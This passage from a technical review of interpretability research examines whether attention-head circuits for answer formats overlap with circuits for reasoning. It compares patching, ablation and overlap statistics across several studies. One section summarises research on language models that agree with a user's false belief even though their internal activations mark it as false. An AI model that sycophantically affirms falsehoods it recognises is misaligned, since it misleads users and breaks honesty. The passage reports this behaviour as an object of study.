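Another approach is to take activations from a written chain of thought and insert them where the model is about to give a direct answer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 word problems. In the clean run, a worked example led the model to write its steps, while the example in the corrupted run gave only an answer. Both examples used the phrase "The answer is", so the researchers could find the point where the model commits to a number.

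For each token in the written steps, they then copied each head's output, one head at a time, to the position just after "The answer is" in the direct-answer run. They measured how close the model's output came to that of the clean run, and how much of the clean run's preference for the right answer it recovered. Because results for single tokens were noisy, they averaged them by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers.

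No single head had a meaningful effect, so the researchers patched the top three heads for each part of speech all at once. This moved the output substantially towards that of the clean run. Activations from a different problem also helped, though less, so the heads were not just carrying the problem's particular numbers. Random activations did not produce this improvement.

Setting the selected heads to zero gave less clear results. The table shows accuracy when the researchers selected heads by how close patching brought the output to that of the clean run.

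| Heads set to zero | Bare equation | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Selected with the same problem's activations | 9.4% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Selected with another problem's activations | 6.3% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Selected with random activations | 18.8% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Chosen at random | 34.4% | 15.6% | 37.5% |

The heads selected with real activations clearly matter more than heads chosen at random. But heads selected for their response to random activations matter almost as much. The difference between 0% and 12.5% is only four answers out of 32. The procedure may partly select heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

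Dura and colleagues warn against treating the selected heads as a pure reasoning circuit. Without these heads, the model sometimes failed to reach the phrase "The answer is", mixed up the worked example with the question, or produced garbled numbers. They think the heads also help the model keep to the chain-of-thought format and put the answer in the right place. The prompts make this mixture likely because the clean and corrupted runs differ in the form of the reply as well as in the reasoning. A head that helps with either could score well, so this set of heads can't be used to determine whether format and reasoning share components.

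*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a simpler transfer. It copies the residual stream at one layer from one position in a written chain of thought into the last position of the direct-answer prompt. The model then writes its answer. This allows comparisons between individual steps, such as the token "48" and the words before it. In a control on Llama 3.1 8B, the study mixed the direction of the copied activation with noise. The success rate fell from 100% with the original direction to 67.0% halfway along the scale and 20.7% at the far end. Most of the successes therefore depended on the information in the activation, but perhaps a fifth did not.

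### From the reasoning to the answer in distilled R1 models

Reasoning models write a long hidden trace and then a separate answer, so some heads have to connect the two. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads in three smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. They ranked heads by how much attention the answer tokens gave to the reasoning in each head, and called the top ones reasoning-focus heads. Most were in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of the Llama version. As the model writes its answer, the attention of these heads moves through the trace in step with the answer, often stopping near words like "wait", where the model had begun to check its work.

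These heads can help explain mistakes. One model dropped the constant term from an algebra answer after writing "C is 0" without justification. One reasoning-focus head attended about five times as strongly as the average head to an earlier remark that a different term was zero, which suggests that the model confused the two terms. But a few heads in early layers scored high on reasoning focus only because they spread their attention evenly and the reasoning was the longest part of the text.

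To test for a causal link, Zhang and colleagues patched the reasoning. They used pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. The models' traces differed in length and wording, so the researchers padded them to equal lengths and gave them the same closing phrases. Patching the residual stream at the token where the reasoning states the answer closed up to about half of the gap. This effect faded in the middle layers, just as patching at the end of the answer began to work. The information apparently moves from the reasoning to the answer in those layers, which is roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are. The researchers didn't patch those heads separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heads move the information.

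The patch had a stronger effect when the reasoning ended with the same "boxed" tag that the final answer had to use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the repeated tag triggers heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. If so, a required format would help the model carry its result into the answer, as long as the reasoning already uses that format.

### Can patching separate recall from reasoning?

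If two abilities depend on different components, disabling the components behind either ability should harm that ability and spare the other. Researchers need to see this in both directions, because one result alone could mean only that one task is easier to disrupt. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) ran this two-way test on recall and reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

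They used 30 prompts for each ability. A recall prompt might ask for the capital of France. The matching reasoning prompt would state that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then ask which continent Paris is in. The reasoning set also included puzzles in which the model had to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translations. Fartale and colleagues compared activations on the two kinds of prompt and found that 239 heads consistently favoured recall and 219 favoured reasoning. They then replaced the activations of the selected layers, heads and neurons or set them to zero:

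| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

Separate circuits would produce this pattern, and the random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But with 30 prompts of each kind, the two large drops amount to only four or five answers. Also, only the reasoning prompts contain the facts the model needs, so some of the "reasoning" heads may simply read information from the prompt. A similar test could compare format with reasoning.

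Fartale and colleagues also conclude that early layers recall and deeper layers reason, across three families of models. But they describe experiments on only the one Qwen model, and their own classification of its layers doesn't support the claim. Only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently favoured reasoning, while those that favoured recall included 17, 19 and 25.

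## Measuring whether two circuits overlap

Once patching has produced one list of heads that matter for the JSON format and another of heads that matter for the arithmetic, the obvious next step is to count the heads on both lists. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union. It divides the number of components that two circuits share by the number in either:

Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

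If two circuits have 30 heads each and share 9, they contain 51 different heads between them, so the overlap is 9/51, or 0.18. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no shared heads score 0.

The same formula works for edges, the connections between components, but it can give a different result. Suppose heads A, B and C are in successive layers. In one circuit, A and B both send signals to C. In the other, A sends a signal to B, and B sends one to C. The circuits have the same three heads, so their head overlap is 1. But they share only one of three edges, B to C, so their edge overlap is 0.33. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine simple tasks in GPT-2 small, every pair had a component overlap of around 0.25 or more, while the edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

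Jaccard overlap also falls when the circuits differ in size. If all 10 heads of a format circuit were among the 40 heads of a reasoning circuit, the overlap would be 10/40 = 0.25, even though every head in the format circuit would be shared. Reporting the share of each circuit that lies inside the other therefore helps. In this example, the shares are 100% of the format circuit and 25% of the reasoning circuit.

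### Chance overlap and matched baselines

Two random sets of heads will also overlap a little. If the circuits have a and b heads and the model has N, random sets of the same sizes will share a × b / N heads on average. For two sets of 30 among the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that is 900/1,024, or about 0.9, so nine shared heads would be about ten times the number expected by chance.

But circuits are not spread evenly through a model. The heads that carry numbers to the last token are mostly in the middle layers, and the heads that read a format instruction may well be there too. If both circuits lie within the same eight layers, which have 256 heads, the expected overlap by chance is 900/256, or about 3.5 heads. Nine shared heads is then only about two and a half times the chance level.

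The hypergeometric test turns this comparison into a probability. For circuits of a and b heads chosen at random from N, the probability of exactly k shared heads is

P(k) = C(b, k) × C(N − b, a − k) / C(N, a)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the values for k and every larger number gives the probability of at least k shared heads. For two sets of 30, the result depends heavily on which heads count as candidates:

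| Shared heads | Candidates: all 1,024 heads | Candidates: the same 256 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 8 |
| 9 or more | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 300 |

Six shared heads would look like strong evidence of overlap when compared with the whole-model baseline, but unremarkable when compared with the layer-matched one. Real circuits rarely fill a block of layers evenly, so a layer-stratified permutation test is more accurate. It shuffles the heads within each layer thousands of times and counts the overlap after each shuffle. Each circuit keeps the same number of heads in every layer, so the choice of layers can't explain any overlap greater than that in the shuffled results.

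*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used both tests on twelve open-weight models. It compared the heads that respond in two tasks. In one, a user states a false belief and asks the model to agree. In the other, the model judges a false statement on its own. The study scored each head by how much its output to the residual stream differed between true and false versions of the statement. For each task, it then took the top √N of the model's N heads. Two random sets of that size would share about one head. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tasks shared 21 of their top 32 heads. Across the models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

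The overlap was significant in every model under the hypergeometric test. It was also significant under the layer-stratified test in all eight models for which Pandey reports that test, with p-values below 1 in 10,000. Phi-4, the model with the lowest shared fraction, is not among those eight. Pandey also reports overlaps of up to 56 times chance, but measures chance against the whole-model baseline. The overlap therefore exceeds what the choice of layers would produce, but we don't know by how much.

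Overlap with unrelated tasks is a stricter baseline than chance. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for the two tasks. The number stayed at 13 when Pandey replaced one task with another that also required judging correctness, and fell to 5 when the replacement did not. Tasks about sentiment and topic still overlapped four to seven times as much as chance, presumably because some heads are active in almost anything the model does. To count as evidence of sharing, a format circuit's overlap with the arithmetic circuit should therefore exceed its overlap with an unrelated circuit, such as one for identifying the language of the prompt.

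The measured overlap also depends on how heads are scored. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching instead, the two tasks' top 15 heads had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still more than expected by chance, but it is a much smaller share than 21 out of 32.

### The most overlap the data allow

Two searches for the same circuit rarely return exactly the same heads, because each uses a limited sample of prompts. To measure this variation, a researcher can split the arithmetic prompts randomly into two halves, find the circuit using each half separately and count the heads that appear in both results. This overlap, called split-half reliability, is the most we can expect between two tasks. If the two halves each give a list of 30 heads, with only 20 in common, we can't expect arithmetic and formatting to share 25.

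Nine shared heads look more substantial against this ceiling. Chance within the middle layers would give 3.5 shared heads and complete sharing about 20, so the observed overlap covers (9 − 3.5)/(20 − 3.5), or a third, of the possible range. The format circuit needs its own split-half test, since it may be harder to find reliably. The comparison between tasks should also use half of the prompts for each circuit, to match the amount of data used to calculate the ceiling.

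Pandey gives a split-half correlation of 0.87 for one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The rank correlation between the two tasks' scores across all of that model's heads was almost as high, at 0.85. But most of those heads matter little to either task. A difference among the top heads would matter more, and the two tasks shared 30 of their top 51.

### Running one task on another task's circuit

Even a large overlap does not guarantee that one circuit can replace the other. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for the name task that contained at least 90% of the components in an established, manually found circuit but had a faithfulness of zero. A circuit can fail because it lacks one crucial connection, such as that from the input to the first MLP block.

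Cross-task faithfulness tests directly whether task B's circuit can perform task A. It uses the faithfulness score described earlier, but keeps B's circuit intact while the model works on A's prompts:

F(A, B) = (M_B − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

M is the metric for task A, such as the logit difference, and M_B is its value when only B's circuit is intact. Only the list of connections comes from task B, and all the activations come from runs on A's prompts.

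In the baker's problem, the logit difference was 3.0 for the clean run and −1.0 for the corrupted run, a gap of 4.0. If keeping only the format circuit intact gives −0.6, which is 0.4 above the corrupted run, its cross-task faithfulness is 0.4/4.0 = 0.1, so the format circuit can do very little of the arithmetic. Some studies then divide this faithfulness by the arithmetic circuit's own, since that circuit may not recover the whole gap either.

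Hanna and colleagues found that overlap was particularly misleading for one pair of tasks. The tasks were to name the country after a phrase like "Tirana, the capital of" and to name a category after a phrase like "diamonds, and other". The circuits for the two tasks had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

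Jaccard overlap cannot reflect this difference because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit was much larger, so it probably contained most of what the capitals task needed, while the smaller circuit lacked much of what the category task needed. The share of one circuit that lies inside the other captures some of this asymmetry, but Hanna and colleagues found that this measure overestimated the similarity of several other pairs.

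Across all pairs of tasks, component overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. Circuits with almost no overlap failed on each other's tasks, and nearly identical circuits succeeded. Between these extremes, overlap predicted cross-task faithfulness poorly. Two versions of a task about choosing a larger number had an overlap of 0.64, close to that of the capitals and category tasks, but each version's circuit worked well on the other version.

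For format and reasoning, the test should therefore check whether each circuit can perform the other's task. If the arithmetic circuit could produce the format but the format circuit could not do the arithmetic, formatting might be using a subset of the arithmetic components. But a large circuit may pass because it includes so much of the model, so the test needs a circuit of the same size for an unrelated task as a control.

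### Is a circuit specific to its task?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. In five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, Li and Subramani identified the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts. A task's circuit was the set of components in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts.

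They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from removing its own circuit, minus the average it loses from removing another task's circuit. They did this both for circuits of heads and whole MLP blocks and for circuits of individual MLP neurons. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP changes how the gradient signal passes back through the network.

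| Units in the circuit | Method | Median share of each prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from one prompt to the next, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of the important neurons recurred across prompts. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, as did analyzing one model with sparse autoencoder features as the units.

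The components that the tasks shared were mostly MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it often does little. Another sent 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the name task, so it may fetch whatever information is important in the prompt.

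In the two Gemma models, the size of the circuits almost guaranteed a large overlap under EAP-IG. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and each circuit consists of the top 10% of the model's components, which is 24. Two circuits made up entirely of MLP blocks would have to share at least 22 of them, whatever the tasks. The actual circuits were over 90% MLP blocks, and those for Boolean logic and the name task were identical. A fair baseline should therefore match component types as well as layers. The circuits in the Llama and Qwen models included many more heads, but their specificity gaps under EAP-IG were also close to zero.

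The hypothesis about formats concerns attention heads, and the results for heads leave more room for separate circuits. Li and Subramani found heads mainly in the parts of the circuits that two tasks did not share. For most tasks, however, removing these exclusive parts harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. When its exclusive components were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%. So at least one kind of reasoning seems to have components that matter much more to it than to other tasks.

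A shared answer format may also have increased some of the overlaps. Under RelP, the colour and science questions had overlaps of 0.46 to 0.86 in individual models. These tasks need different knowledge, but both require a letter as the answer, and their corrupted prompts rearranged the options so that a different letter became correct. Patching would therefore favour the components that select the letter, which could make the tasks appear to share reasoning.

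The choice of attribution method affected circuit overlap more than the choice of task. For the same task and model, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when EAP-IG found both, and about 0.38 when RelP did. A low overlap between a format circuit found with EAP-IG and a reasoning circuit found with RelP could therefore come entirely from the difference in methods. Researchers should find both circuits with the same method, then repeat the comparison with another.

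### Evidence for separate circuits

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared two groups of five tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks tested the rules and vocabulary of English, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The functional tasks required the model to recall facts, keep track of a situation or compare numbers. "Formal" here refers to correct language, not output formats such as JSON.

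For each task, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The median edge overlap was 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.15 between two formal tasks. Because circuits for tasks of the same type were also mostly different from one another, the low overlap between formal and functional tasks does not by itself suggest two separate systems.

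Differences in circuit size explain some of this. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's edges on average, while the one for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24. Nearly all the overlaps were higher than expected for edges chosen uniformly at random, but this baseline is easy to beat because such edges often would not connect the input to the output.

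Cross-task faithfulness separated the groups more clearly than a simple count of shared connections. Circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks did the reverse. Tasks in the same group may therefore depend on a few of the same important connections, which the count weights the same as any others.

The October 2026 study *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* tested a narrower contrast, between arithmetic and language tasks such as verb agreement, again with EAP-IG and five models. In its control task, the models had to write an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 in words, without giving the result. If the arithmetic circuit only processed digits and operators, it should work as well on this task as on arithmetic. The table gives cross-task faithfulness in Qwen3-8B for circuits with the top 2.5% of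 edges. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a test task.

| Circuit | Arithmetic in digits | Arithmetic in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

Arithmetic and verb agreement look largely separate. The arithmetic circuits recovered none of the model's performance on agreement. The agreement circuit recovered 0.24 on arithmetic in digits, but the other language circuits scored between 0.20 and 0.29, so this may be roughly what any circuit of that size recovers. The two arithmetic circuits worked about equally well on each other's tasks, although one task used digits and the other used words.

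The result for the control is less clear. The spelling-out circuit recovered 0.48 on arithmetic, 80% of what the arithmetic circuit itself recovered. The researchers suggest that the spelling-out circuit, at a fixed size of 2.5%, included edges that spelling out did not need. When they instead used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 on each task, the spelling-out circuits became less useful for other tasks.

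Another possible reason is that the study found its circuits using only the first token of the answer. For 2 * 1 + 3, the spelled-out answer begins with "two", so the model only has to move the first number to the end of the prompt. The model also has to do this for arithmetic, so the two tasks could share the components that move numbers and differ in those that calculate. Partial sharing is also plausible for a format circuit, since the model has to move the answer into the right field of a JSON reply.

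### One task in different notations and prompts

We expect more sharing when the task stays the same and only its presentation changes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* compares the top 1% of MLP neurons for arithmetic problems written in digits with the top 1% for the same problems written in words. The average Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian.

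These values are well above the overlap of 0.005 expected for two random sets of that size. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.145 means that each shares about a quarter of its neurons with the other. Among the 13 models, those with more overlap between digits and English were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant.

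The same pattern held for individual problems. In 12 of the 13 models, the digit circuit contributed more to the English problems that the model solved than to those it got wrong. When the digit circuit contributed little, the answer was almost always wrong, but a strong contribution did not guarantee a right answer. A model can therefore have a working arithmetic circuit and still fail to use it for some inputs. A JSON request might cause this kind of failure.

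*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. The researchers looked for heads whose output, when converted directly into words, describes the task. For prompts that ask for the capital of Japan, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces words like "cities". On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

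This selection makes sharing easier to find because it only includes heads whose top words describe the task. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, for another kind of task signal, instructions and examples used mostly different heads. Their threshold was also low, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts.

The researchers tested whether the heads carried the same information. They copied average activations from one kind of prompt into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", and the model answered the intended question more often. Activations from both kinds of prompt had similar effects, but activations from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not help as much. The head that produces "cities" for capitals also produces "companies" when the task is to name a product's manufacturer, so one head can serve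 several tasks while sending a different signal for each.

These heads also responded more weakly on prompts that the model got wrong. When the researchers replaced the heads' activations with a strengthened average from successful prompts, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly. This suggests that shared heads could cause errors without being damaged or switched off, because a change of wording could leave the signal for the right task too weak to outweigh other associations.

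### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they report overlap in different ways. If two circuits of equal size share a fraction s of their components, their Jaccard overlap is s/(2 − s), so Pandey's median of 67% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.50. The table lists the results as the studies report them.

| Study | What it compares | Units | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* | Names and coloured objects | Heads | About 78% |
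| Pandey | Agreeing with false beliefs and judging statements | Heads | 67% (median) |
| Yang and colleagues | Instructions and examples for one task | Heads that name the task | 73% |
| Li and Subramani | Six tasks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks | Jaccard 0.56 |
| Li and Subramani | Six tasks, EAP-IG | MLP neurons | Jaccard near 0 for most pairs |
| *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* | Arithmetic in digits and in English | MLP neurons | Jaccard 0.145 |
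| Hanna and colleagues | Ten formal and functional tasks | Edges | Jaccard 0.11 (median) |

The choice of units explains much of the remaining difference between studies' results. Studies that count heads or MLP blocks mostly find sharing, while studies that count neurons or edges find much less. Both findings can be correct, because two tasks can use the same MLP block but different neurons within it, or the same head but different connections to and from it.

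How closely the tasks are related also matters, but a high overlap does not prove a close relationship. The 2023 study of names and coloured objects examined what the shared heads do and attributed them to a common procedure. Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't establish whether the shared components are also necessary for unrelated tasks. In their experiments, even addition and science questions shared many components.

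Ablation is also good at revealing components that two circuits share, while cross-task faithfulness is good at revealing what one circuit lacks. Suppose a format circuit and an arithmetic circuit have 20 components each, with 15 in common. Ablating either circuit removes all 15 shared components, so both behaviours fail and neither circuit looks specific. To test cross-task faithfulness, we instead keep only the format circuit intact, which leaves the model without five components of the arithmetic circuit. If one of those five carries "19" to the last token, the arithmetic fails and the circuits look separate. This difference is probably why Li and Subramani found so little specificity while the studies of language and arithmetic found separation.

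To test whether formatting and arithmetic share more than the components that almost every task needs, a researcher could find circuits for both, and for several unrelated behaviours, in the same model, using the same method and similar prompts. The researcher would then remove the components common to all the circuits and compare the overlap between the remaining formatting and arithmetic heads with a layer-matched baseline and the split-half ceiling.

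If an unusual number of shared heads remained, the next step would be to ablate only those heads. If this damaged both the JSON and the arithmetic but had little effect on recalling a capital city, it would be good evidence that formatting and arithmetic share heads in a way that most tasks do not, though not that they interfere with each other.

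## Experiments that keep the problem and change the format

The most direct test is to give a model the same problem twice, change only the required answer format, and patch activations between the two runs. A few studies come close, although they use ratings, labels and prompt templates instead of JSON.

### One judgment, two answer formats

Feldhus and colleagues studied inconsistent grading in five models: Gemma-3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama-3.1 8B. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one statement followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how positive a review was and how helpful a reply was. They gave each judgment once as a rating from 1 to 5 and once as a label such as "Yes" or "No".

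The researchers traced a circuit for each format with PEAP, the position-aware gradient method described earlier. They called the components in both circuits the evaluator and those in only one circuit the formatters. For the rating circuits, restoring 200 connections or fewer closed nearly all of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task.

For the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits had 17 attention heads between them, of which three were shared, nine were used only for ratings and five were used only for labels. These counts are not very firm. The paper's table of head roles lists seven label-only heads instead of five, and when the researchers repeated the search with a different rule for passing gradients back, they found 31 shared heads, including the original three.

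The three shared heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers, while eight of the nine rating-only heads are in layers 6 to 26. This doesn't match the order suggested by the names "evaluator" and "formatter", in which the model judges first and formats afterwards. Four of the nine rating-only heads are also in the shared part when the task is to compare two sentences. Appearing on only one list is therefore weak evidence that a head does any formatting.

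The evaluator consists mostly of MLP blocks. The researchers merged the evaluators for three tasks by keeping only the components common to all three. The merged evaluator has three attention heads in Gemma-3-12B, one in Qwen2.5-7B and none in the other three models.

### Removing the shared part

Feldhus and colleagues zeroed the merged evaluator and tested the models on general knowledge to check whether the evaluator is specific to judging. As a control, they zeroed random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. The table gives accuracy on clinical knowledge questions.

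| Model | Heads and MLP blocks removed | Intact | Evaluator removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 and 9 | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 and 8 | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 and 4 | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 and 2 | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 and 3 | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In every model except Gemma-3-12B, removing the evaluator did no more damage than removing a random set, which the researchers take as a sign that the evaluator is specialised for judging. This comparison is weak evidence in the two smallest models, because removing the random sets left their accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Both models still lost about 30 points without the evaluator.

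The evidence that the evaluator matters for judging comes from a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced its activations, one connection after another, with those from the corrupted run. The ratings changed little at first, then collapsed. Zeroing a component only removes its contribution, whereas corrupted activations push the model towards the opposite verdict. We therefore can't conclude from the two results that the same damage makes the model unable to judge while leaving its knowledge intact.

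The most informative results on attention heads come from Gemma-3-12B. Zeroing only its three shared heads lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points on three sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions, while zeroing three random heads had almost no effect. But the model completed factual sentences about as well as before (60.0% against 60.3%), and it lost at most 2.5 points on questions with yes-or-no or true-or-false answers. The three heads may help the model select from a list of options. If so, they belong near the output stage, and "evaluator" is a doubtful name for them.

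### Copying a judgment into the other format

The main experiment tests whether the model can use a judgment made for a rating to choose a label. Feldhus and colleagues stored the evaluator's activations while the model gave a well-formed sentence a rating of, say, 5. They then inserted those activations while the model was deciding whether an ungrammatical sentence was acceptable. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped from negative to positive. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

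| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Helpfulness | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer flipped at least 99% of verdicts on entailment, similarity and helpfulness. The patched model never answered "5", so it had turned a signal from a rating prompt into a word that fit the label prompt. In the other models, flips were mostly rare.

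The researchers argue that a stable judgment passes through fragile formatters, and that when a formatter has to choose among several labels, the signal spreads too thinly for any one label to dominate. But the number of labels explains little of the table. The explanation fits Gemma-3-27B on entailment, which has three labels, and similarity, which has two. Grammar also has two labels, though, and the same model flipped none of those verdicts. Qwen2.5-14B flipped only 5% of the similarity verdicts, while Qwen2.5-7B handled the three labels of entailment without trouble.

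Feldhus and colleagues concede that a failed transfer could also mean that the evaluator's signal is specific to the format. Their steering experiments support this possibility. For each component of the evaluator, they averaged the difference in activation between good and bad items, then added twice that average while the model rated the similarity of two sentences. The table gives the average rating without steering, with a signal taken from ratings on another task, and with a signal taken from yes-or-no answers about similarity.

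| Model | No steering | Signal from another rating task | Signal from yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.86 | 4.95 | 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.94 | 4.98 | 3.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.04 | 4.97 | 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.40 | 4.72 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.71 | 4.66 | 3.70 |

The researchers again attribute the failure to the formatter, which they say can't turn a yes-or-no signal into a rating. But both steered columns use the same rating prompts and therefore the same formatter, which responded strongly to a signal from a different task. If the evaluator encoded judgments the same way for both formats, a signal about similarity itself should have worked at least as well. In a control on Gemma-3-12B, the yes-or-no signal did no better than random vectors of the same size. The failure may have a simpler cause, since the two prompts end in different words and an activation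 may have been applied to a token with a different role.

Transferring the whole pattern from label prompts into rating prompts also had weak effects. The expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations, but in 22 of the 24, the most probable rating reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs. Transfers in the other direction had worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, but giving it a positive label's activations lowered its average grammar rating from 2.29 to 1.65.

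The successful transfers could also have another explanation. Many of the evaluator's MLP blocks act on the tokens of the text being judged, so copying their activations could effectively replace the bad sentence with the good one inside the model, which would then judge the good sentence as usual. Patching only the components at the end of the prompt would show whether a finished judgment can transfer from one format to the other.

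### Shared heads that carry different signals

An attention head can matter in two formats and still send a different signal in each. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied this in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, using seven relations between words, such as opposites. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, followed by a new word to match. They wrote each relation as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple choice in English.

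The researchers averaged each attention head's output over prompts with a consistent relation, patched that average into prompts with scrambled examples, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Patching from one format into another picked out the same heads. But when they summed the top heads' outputs, the sums for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. Sums for different relations in the same format were much more similar.

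The researchers then added these totals to the residual stream while Llama-3.1-70B completed a prompt containing the word "salty". The total from open-ended English examples of opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The total from multiple-choice examples, whose answers began with an opening bracket, raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The heads' outputs therefore encoded the format of the answer as well as the relation.

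Other heads represented the relation in a similar way whatever the format. Adding their outputs from any of the three kinds of prompt raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points. These heads had little effect in the patching experiment, though, and in all four models, none of the top five by this measure were among the top five found by patching. Patching alone could therefore find heads that mix format with content and miss those that represent the content more cleanly.

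This makes the format-specific interpretation of the judging study more plausible, at least outside Qwen2.5-7B. It also complicates the four hypotheses about format and reasoning circuits, because a head that carries both signals as one mixture is neither a clean case of sharing nor a case of conflict. Opiełka and colleagues did not examine whether the mixture makes any answers worse.

### Late heads with a negative effect

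The judging study also shows what looks like suppression. Feldhus and colleagues describe head 6 of layer 47, the last layer of Gemma-3-12B, as inhibitory. On the grammar task, it belongs to the label circuit and has a consistently negative score at the output position. They suggest that it dampens the rating signal so that the model can output the label. They found the same head on the similarity task, along with two others in layers 26 and 27.

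Because the scores come from pairs of prompts that differ only in content, they don't show whether the inhibitory heads suppress a competing format. A negative score means that a head's response to the content pushes against the correct verdict. The scores are also gradient estimates, and the study reports no experiment that removes the inhibitory heads on their own.

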